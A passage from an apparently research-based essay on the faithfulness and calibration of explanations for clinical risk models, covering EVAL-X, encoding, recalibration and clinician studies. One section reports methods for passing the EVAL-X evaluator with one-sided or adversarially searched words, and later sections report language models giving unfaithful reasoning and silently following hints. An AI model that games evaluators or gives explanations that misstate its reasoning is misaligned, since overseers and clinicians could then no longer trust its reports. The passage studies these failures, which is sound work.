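In a task to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. The ranking is good evidence that REAL-X selects medically useful regions, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it measures plausibility.

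EVAL-X is less useful for choosing between confidence maximisation and output matching. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues report its accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy depends only on the predicted class, so it can't distinguish between the invented patient's two sets, which both lead to a prediction of death. Scoring the probabilities by log-likelihood would distinguish between them, and it favours the matching set, as the calculation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence showed.

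### Passing EVAL-X with one-sided words

Hsia and colleagues also found ways to pass EVAL-X with encoded explanations. They counted an explanation as encoded if a method produced it from the predicted label alone. By their rule, EVAL-X caught an encoded explanation if accuracy dropped by more than 10%.

Their first method counts how often each word appears in positive and negative film reviews. Once the model has labelled a review, the method shows the words in it that are most typical of that label. With ten words, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, close enough to the model's 92.5% to pass, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%. With one word it reached only 61.5%, so the one-word explanations failed the test.

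The second method looks for a word that makes EVAL-X itself predict the desired label, and a single word is enough for anyone with access to the EVAL-X network. For the case without access, the researchers trained four models to imitate EVAL-X and combined their votes. The resulting explanations passed on accuracy when they contained at least 50 words.

The first method reveals more about the dispute. The words it selects carry information about the reviews, so EVAL-X correctly scores them as predictive. But they don't show how the model reached its prediction, and they are one-sided by design. In a mixed review that the model labels positive, the method shows the praise and leaves out the complaints, and EVAL-X's accuracy doesn't reflect this omission.

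### A formal definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues define encoding by asking whether the choice of evidence adds information to its content. A method encodes if, for some share of its explanations:

P(outcome, given the values shown and the fact that the method chose them) ≠ P(outcome, given the values shown)

They analyse a case with three yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be yes or no. The third input determines which of the other two matters, and the outcome agrees with that one 90% of the time. In a clinical version, based on an example from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, a heart scan predicts the outcome for patients with chest pain if troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, and a chest X-ray predicts it if troponin is normal.

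Suppose a method shows only the relevant image. A heart scan by itself agrees with the outcome in 70% of patients, because it is informative for only half of them. But when the method shows the heart scan, someone who knows its rule can infer from that choice that the hidden troponin result was abnormal, and that the scan is right 90% of the time in such patients.

The EVAL-X scores below use the average log-likelihood, so values closer to zero are better.

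| What the method shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| Always troponin | No | −0.693 |
| Always the heart scan | No | −0.611 |
| Only the relevant image | Yes | −0.441 |
| Troponin and the relevant image | No | −0.325 |

With no limit on length, an explanation that doesn't encode gets the best score. Puli and colleagues prove that this always holds for EVAL-X, and they call the property weak detection. If the explanation can show only one input, however, the encoding method scores higher than both methods that don't encode. EVAL-X therefore lacks strong detection, which requires every method that doesn't encode to score above every method that does. Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, achieves strong detection by measuring the extra information in the selection. They used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of film-review sentiment.

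The ROAR and FRESH tests train a model on whatever the explanation leaves out and check whether accuracy drops. Both give their best possible score to the method that shows only the relevant image, because the remaining inputs can't predict the outcome without it. Tests that look only at what is left after removing the evidence, including comprehensiveness, can therefore miss encoding.

Confidence maximisation can also encode under this definition. In the earlier example with five findings, knowing that the method favours alarming findings changes what a reader should conclude about the hidden findings, and therefore about the risk.

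Output matching avoids this under ideal conditions. Suppose the model's probabilities are correct, and its output on a set of findings is the true average risk of all patients who share those findings. If the match is exact, every patient for whom the method shows that set has the risk that the set implies, so knowing the rule adds no information about the patient's risk. The argument is weaker when a short display matches only approximately, and it fails if the model replaces hidden findings with zeros, because its output is then not an average over real patients.

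### Counting shifts in probability

Some tests measure only whether a change to the input changes the predicted class. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) object in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that such a test treats a shift in a class's probability from 49% to 51% as important and one from 1% to 49% as irrelevant, although the second is far larger.

They studied explanations that language models write for their own answers. An existing test inserts a word into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question as its explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They first measure the effect of each inserted word by the total variation distance:

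distance = ½ × the sum, over all classes, of |probability before − probability after|

They then calculate the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. The correlation is 1 if the relationship is perfect and 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence.

When the largest Llama 2 model wrote its explanations after its answers, the two tests gave opposite rankings for ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and ComVE, which asks which of two sentences makes no sense. The old test found 24.1% of explanations unfaithful on ECQA and 70.0% on ComVE, while the new test gave ComVE the higher correlation, at 0.172 compared with 0.083 for ECQA. The ECQA explanations did well on the old test because they repeated much of the question. The new test's highest correlation on any task was 0.411, which leaves much of the models' behaviour unexplained, and the test covered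 only inserted adjectives and adverbs.

We can adapt the test to the invented patient by hiding each finding in turn. With two classes, the total variation distance is the size of the change in the risk.

| Hidden finding | New risk | Change in risk | Does the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 0.198 | 0.352 | Yes |
| Low blood pressure | 0.269 | 0.281 | Yes |
| Normal consciousness | 0.750 | 0.200 | No |
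| Age | 0.378 | 0.172 | Yes |
| Good urine output | 0.646 | 0.096 | No |

A test that counts only changes of class therefore favours the maximising set, while a test that measures the change in risk ranks normal consciousness above age. The correlation between whether a feature is shown and how much it changes the risk is 0.80 for the set of lactate, blood pressure and consciousness, 0.67 for the maximising set, and 0.31 for the matching set.

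The argument that probabilities matter therefore doesn't by itself support output matching, even though both use the same distance. Siegel and colleagues use that distance to measure how much each part of the input influences the model, which is closer to process faithfulness. The matching set does badly because it includes urine output, the least influential finding, to bring the total close to 55%.

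## Matching a model whose probabilities are wrong

Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and fidelity error all compare a model's outputs with other outputs of the same model, and none of them uses patient outcomes. An explanation can therefore exactly reproduce a model's 86% risk of death even though only 45% of such patients die. This faithful explanation would still misinform the doctor about the patient.

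Nnamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is faithful to the model's logic and not to clinical truth, and they count exposing a model's faults as a merit. That defence works for faults a reader can see, such as reliance on an irrelevant measurement. A wrong probability is harder to spot, because the findings presented with it may be accurate and medically sensible.

### Measuring calibration error

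Nobody can check the calibration of a single prediction, since the patient either dies or survives. Researchers instead group patients with similar predicted risks and compare each group's average prediction with the share who died. Expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of patients in the group) × |average predicted risk − share who died|

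Suppose a model gives 100 patients one of two risks.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Deaths | Share who died | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.50 |

The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.23. It doesn't show whether the model overstates or understates risk, and it averages a small gap for most patients with a very large one for the rest. It also doesn't measure usefulness. If a model gave all 100 patients a 15% risk, its error would be zero, but the doctor would learn nothing from it about any particular patient.

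### An error that survives the selection

For the intensive-care model, Nnamdi and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.254 with the five-unit evidence sets and 0.259 with the full records, a difference of only 0.005. Averaged over five training runs, the error with five units was 0.280. They don't say which version of the measure they use, but an average gap of about 26 percentage points is large under any version.

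They present the similarity as a success, and it is one by the standard of output matching. The selected evidence moves the model's probability by 4 points on average, so it could hardly correct an error of 26 points. They also report that the evidence sets are sometimes better calibrated than the full model. This isn't a merit under output matching, because a set can only be better calibrated than the model by departing from the model's predictions.

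The counts of correct and incorrect predictions indicate that the model overestimated the risk for patients it predicted would die. It was right about 8,032 of the 11,179 test patients and wrong about 3,147. If 11.5% of the test patients died, as in the whole data set, there were about 1,286 deaths. If the model predicted all of them, its 3,147 errors were all false alarms, so it predicted death for 4,433 patients, of whom 29% died. If it missed some deaths, that share is lower. Assuming the usual cut-off of 50%, the model gave every patient it predicted would die a risk above 50%, but at most 29% of them died.

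### How balanced training inflates risk

A likely cause is class-balanced training, which Nnamdi and colleagues used for both parts of their model. When only 11.5% of patients die, a network can reach a low error by predicting survival for nearly everyone. Class-balanced training counters this by giving each death more weight, so that deaths and survivals count equally overall.

The effect on the probabilities follows from the training loss. For patients whose true risk is p, let q be the model's output and w the extra weight on deaths:

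average loss = −w · p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest when:

q / (1 − q) = w · p / (1 − p)

The weight that balances the classes is w = 0.885 / 0.115 = 7.70, and its natural logarithm is 2.04. An ideally trained model therefore adds 2.04 to every patient's log-odds of death.

| True risk | Output after ideal balancing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 11.5% | 50% |
| 30% | 77% |
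| 60% | 92% |

A patient at average risk gets an output of 50%, so such a model predicts death for everyone at above-average risk. This would explain the many false alarms. An average gap of 26 points is also well within the range in the table. For Patient B, whose output was 0.861, subtracting 2.04 from the log-odds gives a risk of about 0.45.

This idealised calculation assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss and that the weights balanced the classes exactly. The model also adds the log-odds from its two parts, which the researchers trained separately. A balanced part gives log-odds of zero when its evidence favours neither outcome, so if the measurements and the text are independent once the outcome is known, the sum is what one balanced model would give and needs the same correction. But both parts also receive the same X-ray and electrocardiogram data, so the sum counts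 those findings twice. This tends to push probabilities towards 0 or 1, and subtracting a fixed amount can't undo that. The researchers could test the explanation by retraining the model without the weights, but they report no such comparison.

### Miscalibration in other clinical models

Other intensive-care models have different errors. Pardo, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework*, tested networks that predict death from the last 48 hours of a stay, using databases from Boston, Amsterdam, Bern and many American hospitals. The networks ranked patients very well, with AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.986. To check the probabilities, the researchers calculated a calibration slope and intercept, which describe the line that best turns predictions into observed risks:

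log-odds of observed death = intercept + slope × log-odds of the prediction

A perfectly calibrated model has a calibration slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slopes were between 2.78 and 3.53, and every intercept was positive. A slope of 3 means that the predictions are not extreme enough. Ignoring the intercept, an output of 60% corresponds to a risk of 77%, and an output of 40% to a risk of 23%.

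These networks also had class-balanced training, but ideal balancing would produce a slope of 1 and a negative intercept, between about −2.6 and −1.6 for the death rates of 7% to 17% in these databases. Their loss function also included a "focal" term, which gives less weight to patients the model already classifies well and may have compressed the probabilities. Pardo and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to separate severe cases from mild ones rather than to estimate the chance of imminent death, and they don't attribute the errors to balancing. Whatever the cause, correcting a model requires comparing its predictions with outcomes, because knowing that it had balanced training isn't enough.

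The study also shows that checks on an explanation reveal little about calibration. The researchers explained each prediction with three attribution techniques and ran automatic checks, such as whether the techniques agreed and whether the explanation referred to exactly the model under test. All the checks passed on all four databases, although the mortality probabilities needed recalibration on every one. The display for doctors sorts patients into four states by applying thresholds to the raw probabilities. For 54% to 85% of the patients who died, it never settled on "dead within 48 hours", even though the same networks identified 89% to 95% of deaths with a cut-off chosen on the test data. The researchers have not yet tested whether recalibration would fix the display.

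It is harder to tell how common such errors are in models that hospitals already use. Al-Harthy (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based prognostic modeling in temporomandibular disorders and chronic orofacial pain*, writes that regression models for predicting jaw and facial pain are often poorly calibrated and that many studies don't report clearly whether calibration was checked. But the review gives no count, found only 11 prognostic studies, and covers research models rather than deployed ones. Pardo and colleagues mention a widely deployed sepsis model that did considerably worse outside the hospital that developed it, though its calibration may not have failed. This evidence justifies checking every model's calibration before explaining it, but it doesn't support an estimate of how many deployed models would fail that check.

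### Three ways to present the prediction

If a hospital knows that its model is miscalibrated, it can explain the raw output anyway, recalibrate the model and explain the corrected output, or explain the raw output and report the known error. For Patient B, using the idealised correction, the policies would look like this:

| Policy | Probability shown | Probability the evidence should match |
|---|---|---|
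| Explain the raw output | 86% | 86% |
| Recalibrate, then explain | 45% | 45% |
| Explain the raw output and report its error | 86%, with a note that about 45% of patients with this output died | 86% |

Explaining the raw output suits an engineer looking for faults, because it shows the model as it is. It is the worst choice for a doctor who will act on the number, because an explanation that closely matches the model's 86% seems to support that figure and gives the doctor another reason to believe it.

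Reporting the error keeps the explanation faithful to the deployed model, but the note has to tell the doctor the observed risk among earlier patients with the same output. "Expected calibration error: 0.26" would be useless to the doctor because it gives neither the direction of the error nor its size for this patient. Even with a good note, the doctor has two different risk figures, and the findings in the explanation were chosen to fit the model's incorrect one.

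Recalibration gives the doctor a single probability that matches observed rates. The explanation then no longer describes the original model, but if the hospital acts on the corrected output, the correction is part of what needs explaining. It is also easy to describe. If the invented model's log-odds were all 2.0 too high, correcting them would change the baseline from −2.0 to −4.0 and leave the five contributions unchanged. For bedside use this seems the best of the three policies, provided that the hospital has enough recent outcomes to fit the correction and keeps checking it.

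Recalibration adjusts the predicted risk to match the average risk of patients who receive the same output, but it can't make a model use information that it ignores. If the intensive-care model did ignore Patient 5's coma scores, it would still ignore them after recalibration.

### What recalibration does to the selected evidence

Most recalibration methods preserve order, so a higher raw probability becomes a higher corrected one. With two classes, this means that recalibration can't change which set maximises confidence in a given class. If g is the correction, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of that class on two sets:

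if q₁ > q₂, then g(q₁) > g(q₂)

The set that came first therefore still comes first. This requires g to be strictly increasing and the same for every set. With more than two classes, even a simple correction can change which set comes first, because the corrected probability also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other classes.

Output matching depends on distances, and an order-preserving correction can change those. In this example, the correction subtracts 2 from all the log-odds.

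| | Raw probability | Distance from full record | Corrected probability | Distance from full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.500 | – | 0.119 | – |
| Set A | 0.560 | 0.060 | 0.147 | 0.028 |
| Set B | 0.435 | 0.065 | 0.094 | 0.025 |

Set A is the closest match before the correction, and set B is the closest afterwards. When probabilities are low, a step up in log-odds changes the probability more than an equal step down, so the set above the target becomes a worse match relative to the set below. The ranking can reverse only if the two sets are almost equally close to the target and lie on opposite sides of it. It doesn't reverse if the method measures distance in log-odds, because subtracting the same amount from every value leaves the differences unchanged.

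Confidence maximisation is less stable than the result about order suggests, because the predicted class can change. Subtracting 2 from the invented patient's log-odds lowers the risk from 55% to 14%, so the model predicts survival. A method that explains the predicted class would switch from showing lactate and blood pressure to showing normal consciousness and good urine output. The closest matching set of three would still be lactate, blood pressure and urine output, with a corrected risk of 16.8%.

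A more practical danger is correcting the probability on the full record but not those on the evidence sets. The search would then compare numbers on different scales. For the invented patient, it would look for a raw probability near 14%, and the closest set of three would be lactate, normal consciousness and good urine output, at 15.4%. The mismatch alone would tilt the display towards reassuring findings.

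### Explaining calibrated probabilities

In *Calibrated Explanations*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2023) build recalibration into the explanation method. They assume that explaining a poorly calibrated model has questionable value for decisions, because the explanation's feature weights describe contributions to a wrong probability.

Their method uses Venn-Abers calibration, which requires a set of labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each new patient, it fits two non-decreasing curves from the model's score to the observed frequency of the outcome, once as if the patient had the outcome and once as if not. The two curves give an upper probability p₁ and a lower probability p₀, which the method combines into one estimate:

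p = p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁)

If p₀ is 0.40 and p₁ is 0.50, the estimate is 0.455, and the gap between p₀ and p₁ indicates how uncertain it is. The curves can have flat stretches, where different raw scores map to the same frequency, so two evidence sets with different raw confidence could tie after this kind of calibration.

The method then changes one feature at a time to other values found in the calibration data:

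weight of a feature = calibrated probability for the patient − average calibrated probability with other values of that feature

In one example, a patient's calibrated probability of diabetes is about 0.6. The display shows high glucose with a weight of 0.11 towards diabetes, and age and number of pregnancies with weights of about 0.07 each against it. Each weight has its own uncertainty interval.

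Löfström and colleagues tested the method on 25 data sets. Repeating an explanation with the same model and data gave practically identical weights. They also retrained and recalibrated the models 30 times on resampled data and measured how much the weight of the most influential feature varied. The average variance was 0.015 for one type of model and 0.012 for another, compared with 0.016 for the models' own uncalibrated probabilities. They conclude that the method is fairly robust.

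A feature's weight is usually much smaller than a probability, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. A variance of 0.015 is a standard deviation of about 0.12, slightly more than the weight of glucose in the diabetes example. The experiments also test only whether explanations are repeatable, so it remains an assumption that calibrated explanations lead to better decisions.

### Calibration on masked records

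A model that is well calibrated on full records can still be badly calibrated on partial ones. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measured this with a different calibration error, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed outcome frequencies and predicted probabilities, so its values aren't comparable with the 0.26 for the intensive-care model.

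They prove that, for a set of visible features:

predictive power = baseline bias + information about the outcome − calibration error

Baseline bias is the error of the fully masked prediction. The predictive power of a set of features is how much the average log-likelihood of the true outcome improves when the model is given that set instead of a fully masked input. An informative set can therefore look unimportant merely because the model's probabilities on it are poorly calibrated.

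They also give a bound on how far poor calibration can distort the explanation of a single case, but it is too loose to be of much practical use, so the experiments are better evidence. The squared difference in SHAP scores, averaged over features, is at most twice the largest calibration error plus √(8 · ln(1/δ)), with probability 1 − δ. For 95% certainty, the second term alone is 4.9, but SHAP scores for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their squared difference can never exceed 4.

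The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw class scores by a constant T chosen on unmasked data. This often made calibration worse on masked inputs. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, divides masking levels into ranges by the share of the input that is masked and fits a separate T for each range. The table shows the largest calibration error across these levels.

| Model and data | Uncalibrated | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
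|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, photographs | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ResNet50, photographs | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Simple network, credit data | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Tabular ResNet, credit data | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

ReCalX needed only 200 validation cases, with ten masked copies of each case at every level. The improvement was usually large, but it was 7% in the last row.

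Better calibration also changed which features looked important. On data about electricity prices, Decker and colleagues removed the three features that SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model. Its loss rose by 33% when the ranking came from the recalibrated model and by 24% when it came from the original, so the features ranked highest after recalibration mattered more. This test measured importance across a whole data set, and the main results concern subjects such as electricity, credit and photographs, so they don't show that recalibration would improve a patient's evidence set.

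ReCalX would also need changes before it could be used with the intensive-care model. Its temperature T depends on how much of the input is hidden, so recalibration can change how sets of different sizes rank by confidence. Suppose one visible hour gives log-odds of 1.0 (a probability of 0.731) and five give 0.8 (0.690). With T = 2 for the single hour and T = 1 for the five, the probabilities become 0.622 and 0.690, so the larger set now gives the higher confidence. This reversal would affect any rule for when to stop adding evidence.

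The other, more basic difficulty is that temperature scaling can't change an output of 50%, because it divides the log-odds by T and the log-odds of 50% are zero. If balanced training has turned a true risk of 11.5% into 50%, temperature scaling can't undo this. The correction would need an added constant as well as a divisor, fitted separately for each level of masking. Decker and colleagues note that other strictly increasing corrections meet their conditions, and name transformations of this kind for models that predict numbers instead of classes.

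## What clinicians do with the evidence they are shown

The main practical argument against confidence maximisation is that a doctor who sees only the findings that point towards death is likely to think death more probable than the model does, and may choose the wrong treatment. Jethani and colleagues derived this danger from probability theory and left its effect on human decisions to future research. A brief search in October 2026 found no experiment that gives some clinicians one-sided evidence and others matched evidence for the same prediction. The nearest experiments compare explanations with no explanation, or vary how well an explanation fits the model or medical knowledge.

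### Biased models with and without explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is wrong. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

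Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with AI predictions. The predictions came from a standard model in three of those six cases and from a model with a systematic bias in the other three. The researchers randomly chose 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations as well, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
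|---|---|
| Standard model, predictions only | +2.9 |
| Standard model, with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model, predictions only | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with explanations | −9.1 |

Explanations improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased model by 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The true effect could be anything from slight harm to recovery of more than half the accuracy lost to the biased model. The study is good evidence that these explanations don't fully protect clinicians from a biased model, but not that they are useless.

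According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so they did reveal the fault. An engineer with time to investigate might have recognised the problem, but clinicians diagnosing a patient mostly didn't benefit from seeing it. This weakens the argument that process faithfulness protects patients by exposing a model's errors.

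Studies of accurate models have had mixed results on whether explanations improve clinicians' accuracy more than predictions alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with predictions and heat maps, but the increase from adding heat maps was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), by contrast, 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone. The size of a dermatologist's gain was unrelated to experience.

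### Trust in explanations that look medically right

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), Han, Ektefaie and colleagues varied faithfulness and agreement with domain knowledge separately. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students a highlighted region of an image together with an "F-score". This score is the share of slightly altered inputs on which the explanation's simple model gives about the same output as the model it explains.

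Han and colleagues invented the models and explanations. They drew the highlighted regions by hand, made each F-score either very high or very low, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays.

| Change in the explanation | Effect on doctors' trust | Effect on students' trust |
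|---|---|---|
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, high F-score | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant instead of irrelevant region, low F-score | +1.11 | 0.00 |
| High instead of low F-score, relevant region | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High instead of low F-score, irrelevant region | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the doctors' responses to the region were statistically significant. Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for the claim about experts is much stronger. The claim about laypeople rests on one significant result out of four, from a task about the sex of butterflies in which the doctors served as the laypeople.

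The results also don't show that doctors ignore faithfulness. The effect of +0.82 had a p-value of 0.0026, just above the significance threshold of 0.0014 (0.05 divided by the study's 36 tests). Han and colleagues give the threshold as 0.0001, but the results they mark as significant fit 0.0014. Doctors may well have cared about the F-score once the region looked right.

If doctors mainly trust what agrees with their knowledge, they will probably trust the one-sided but medically sensible display for the invented patient, and a printed fidelity error may not make them much more cautious. This is an inference, because Han and colleagues measured willingness to recommend a model, not estimates of a patient's risk.

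### Checking the figures of 17.7% and 25.8%

Doctors' diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% when they had explanations written by a language model and by 25.8% when they had only a basic prediction, Digital Health Insights reported in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The figures come from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025). *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

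The numbers are right, but they are percentage points, and the report leaves out the starting level. The 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, entering up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 cases. Without AI, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. Increases of 17.7 and 25.8 points bring this to about 29% and about 37%. A relative increase of 17.7% would have raised it to only 13.5%.

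The basic "prediction only" display also included the model's confidence, so the doctors who improved most saw a diagnosis and a confidence figure, without reasons. But the confidence interval for the 8.1-point difference between the two displays ran from 20.7 points in favour of the basic display to 4.4 points in favour of the written explanations (p = 0.268). With only about 38 doctors per display, the study is too small to show which is better.

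Xu and colleagues also found that wrong AI predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, which they attribute to expertise. A simpler explanation is that the doctors had little accuracy to lose, since they started at 11.5%. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study started at 73.0% and fell by 11.3 points. A fall that large would have left the doctors in Xu and colleagues' study with almost no correct answers.

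The low starting level also affects Xu and colleagues' count of "deferential" participants, who answered correctly only when the AI was right. Each doctor saw an average of two or three cases with a wrong prediction. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right would get all of these wrong 69% to 78% of the time, and so usually look deferential. The deferential share was 19 points higher when doctors saw the AI's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they diagnosed first. This comparison is more informative because the order was assigned at random, but with about 19 doctors in each group, the difference is three or four people.

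### One-sided reasons and overconfidence

The same researchers provide the closest evidence on whether a one-sided argument misleads people. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from a harmless mole with the help of a classifier that was right in 10 of every 12 cases. A language model wrote reasons for whatever the classifier predicted. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, for example, the text matched the mole's irregular features to the criteria for melanoma.

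| Display | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and model confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Written reasons for the prediction | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written reasons made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. The extra harm from wrong predictions was statistically significant after adjustment (p = 0.035). Since the AI was usually right, people given written reasons still did better on average.

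Compared with the basic display, written reasons add 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtract 6.5 when it is wrong, so they help overall only if the AI is right more than 58% of the time. For predictions that are right 55% of the time, the reasons would do slightly more harm than good. This assumes that the effects are the same for uncertain cases as for the whole sample, which Xu and colleagues did not test. They also had no group that read reasons for and against the prediction, so the persuasive effect may come from fluent writing rather than one-sidedness.

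Doctors responded differently. With written explanations, their confidence in their diagnoses rose by about 3.5 points, but it also tracked their accuracy much better, with a correlation of 0.494 compared with 0.084 without AI. Xu and colleagues suspect that doctors are wary of language models and therefore think harder about what they read. These results are evidence that supportive reasons don't always make clinicians overconfident.

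Other studies of confidence have mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations increased dermatologists' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system. Greater confidence is an improvement only if it rises mainly for correct diagnoses. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants tended to be more confident in wrong outputs when the model gave more explanation, but their confidence in correct outputs stayed similar.

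*Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of textual and visual explanations for clinical decisions, measured how often participants marked a finding as "definitely present" instead of "maybe present". The type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants were most certain when both the advice and the explanation were correct, which is the pattern a useful explanation should produce.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

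In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller argued that people who receive a recommendation often accept or reject it without engaging with the explanation. He proposed a different kind of decision support, called evaluative AI, that gives no recommendation. The doctor decides which hypotheses to consider, and the system presents the evidence for and against each one.

For the invented patient, this would produce the same two lists as explaining death and survival separately, but the doctor would have to weigh them without the model's 55% estimate.

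The proposal suits diagnosis better than risk prediction. A doctor choosing between pneumonia and heart failure has to find out which fits the patient, and can order another test if the evidence conflicts. A predicted risk of death combines many weak influences, which few people can add up in their heads.

The nearest clinical experiment is by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one scan. Radiologists worked without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

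- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- the five most likely diagnoses in order, with a short justification for each;
- a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

In the researchers' example, the list of five diagnoses includes a mass in the eye socket as evidence for lymphoma and the patient's liver and spine lesions as evidence against it.

| Output | Radiologists' gain over no help (points) | GPT-4's own accuracy |
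|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 | 75% |
| Five diagnoses | +2.5 | 65% for the top answer, 80% for the list |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 | 80% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant, and it was significantly larger than the gain from the list, by 9.7 points. But the radiologists also received worse advice with the list, because GPT-4's top answer was right 15 percentage points less often than with step-by-step reasoning. The result therefore doesn't clearly count against showing evidence on several hypotheses. Length is a less likely cause of the difference, because the two outputs averaged 209 and 189 words.

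The experiment doesn't test Miller's proposal either, because GPT-4 chose and ranked the hypotheses, and its first choice works as a recommendation. A fair test would give every group the same model conclusions and vary only the evidence, with one group seeing no ranking.

Doctors may also dislike some forms of opposing evidence. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants often ruled out other diagnoses when they wrote their own explanations, yet experts gave such explanations low scores. Some participants wanted more information, while others worried about cognitive overload. These are opinions about explanations, so they don't show which kind leads to better decisions.

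### Whether language models' explanations are faithful

Step-by-step reasoning can help a radiologist even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its diagnosis, because the radiologist can check each step against the scan. But the radiologist can't use unfaithful reasoning to work out what would have changed the model's answer.

In *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness on 20 questions from MedQA, a dataset based on the US medical licensing examination. They changed or removed a concept in each question, such as a clinical factor, and recorded how much the model's answers shifted. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these shifts and the importance the model's explanation gave each concept.

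| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Faithfulness when explaining after answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92% | 0.169 | 0.063 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 78% | 0.217 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 44% | 0.286 | 0.418 |

The last column is closest to a doctor receiving an answer and then asking for the reasons. The scores are low, but 20 questions are too few to measure them precisely. Across the three models and six ways of prompting, 16 of the 18 confidence intervals for medical questions included zero. McMillan and colleagues report that faithfulness falls as accuracy rises, but the intervals for the three models overlap so much that this finding is only tentative. The method also relies on language models to identify the concepts and judge their importance, which adds errors.

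Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, reached a similar conclusion about three widely used commercial models. The models' written reasoning steps often had no causal effect on their medical answers, and the models followed hints placed in the question without mentioning them. The order of the answer options had little influence.

Neither study measured what clinicians did with the explanations. Spitzer and colleagues measured what radiologists did, but not whether the reasoning was faithful. It is therefore unknown whether more faithful medical explanations lead to better decisions. The models in these studies are much less capable than the leading models of October 2026, so the scores may not apply to current systems.

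### When the exact probability matters

A treatment threshold shows when a misleading impression of risk changes a decision. Suppose a treatment gives a benefit B to patients who would otherwise die, and does harm H to patients who would have survived anyway. If p is the probability of death, treatment is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as:

p > H / (B + H)

The threshold is 20% if a treatment's harm is a quarter of its benefit, and 70% for a dangerous treatment whose harm and benefit are in the ratio 7 to 3. The table shows what a doctor who took each probability at face value would do for the invented patient.

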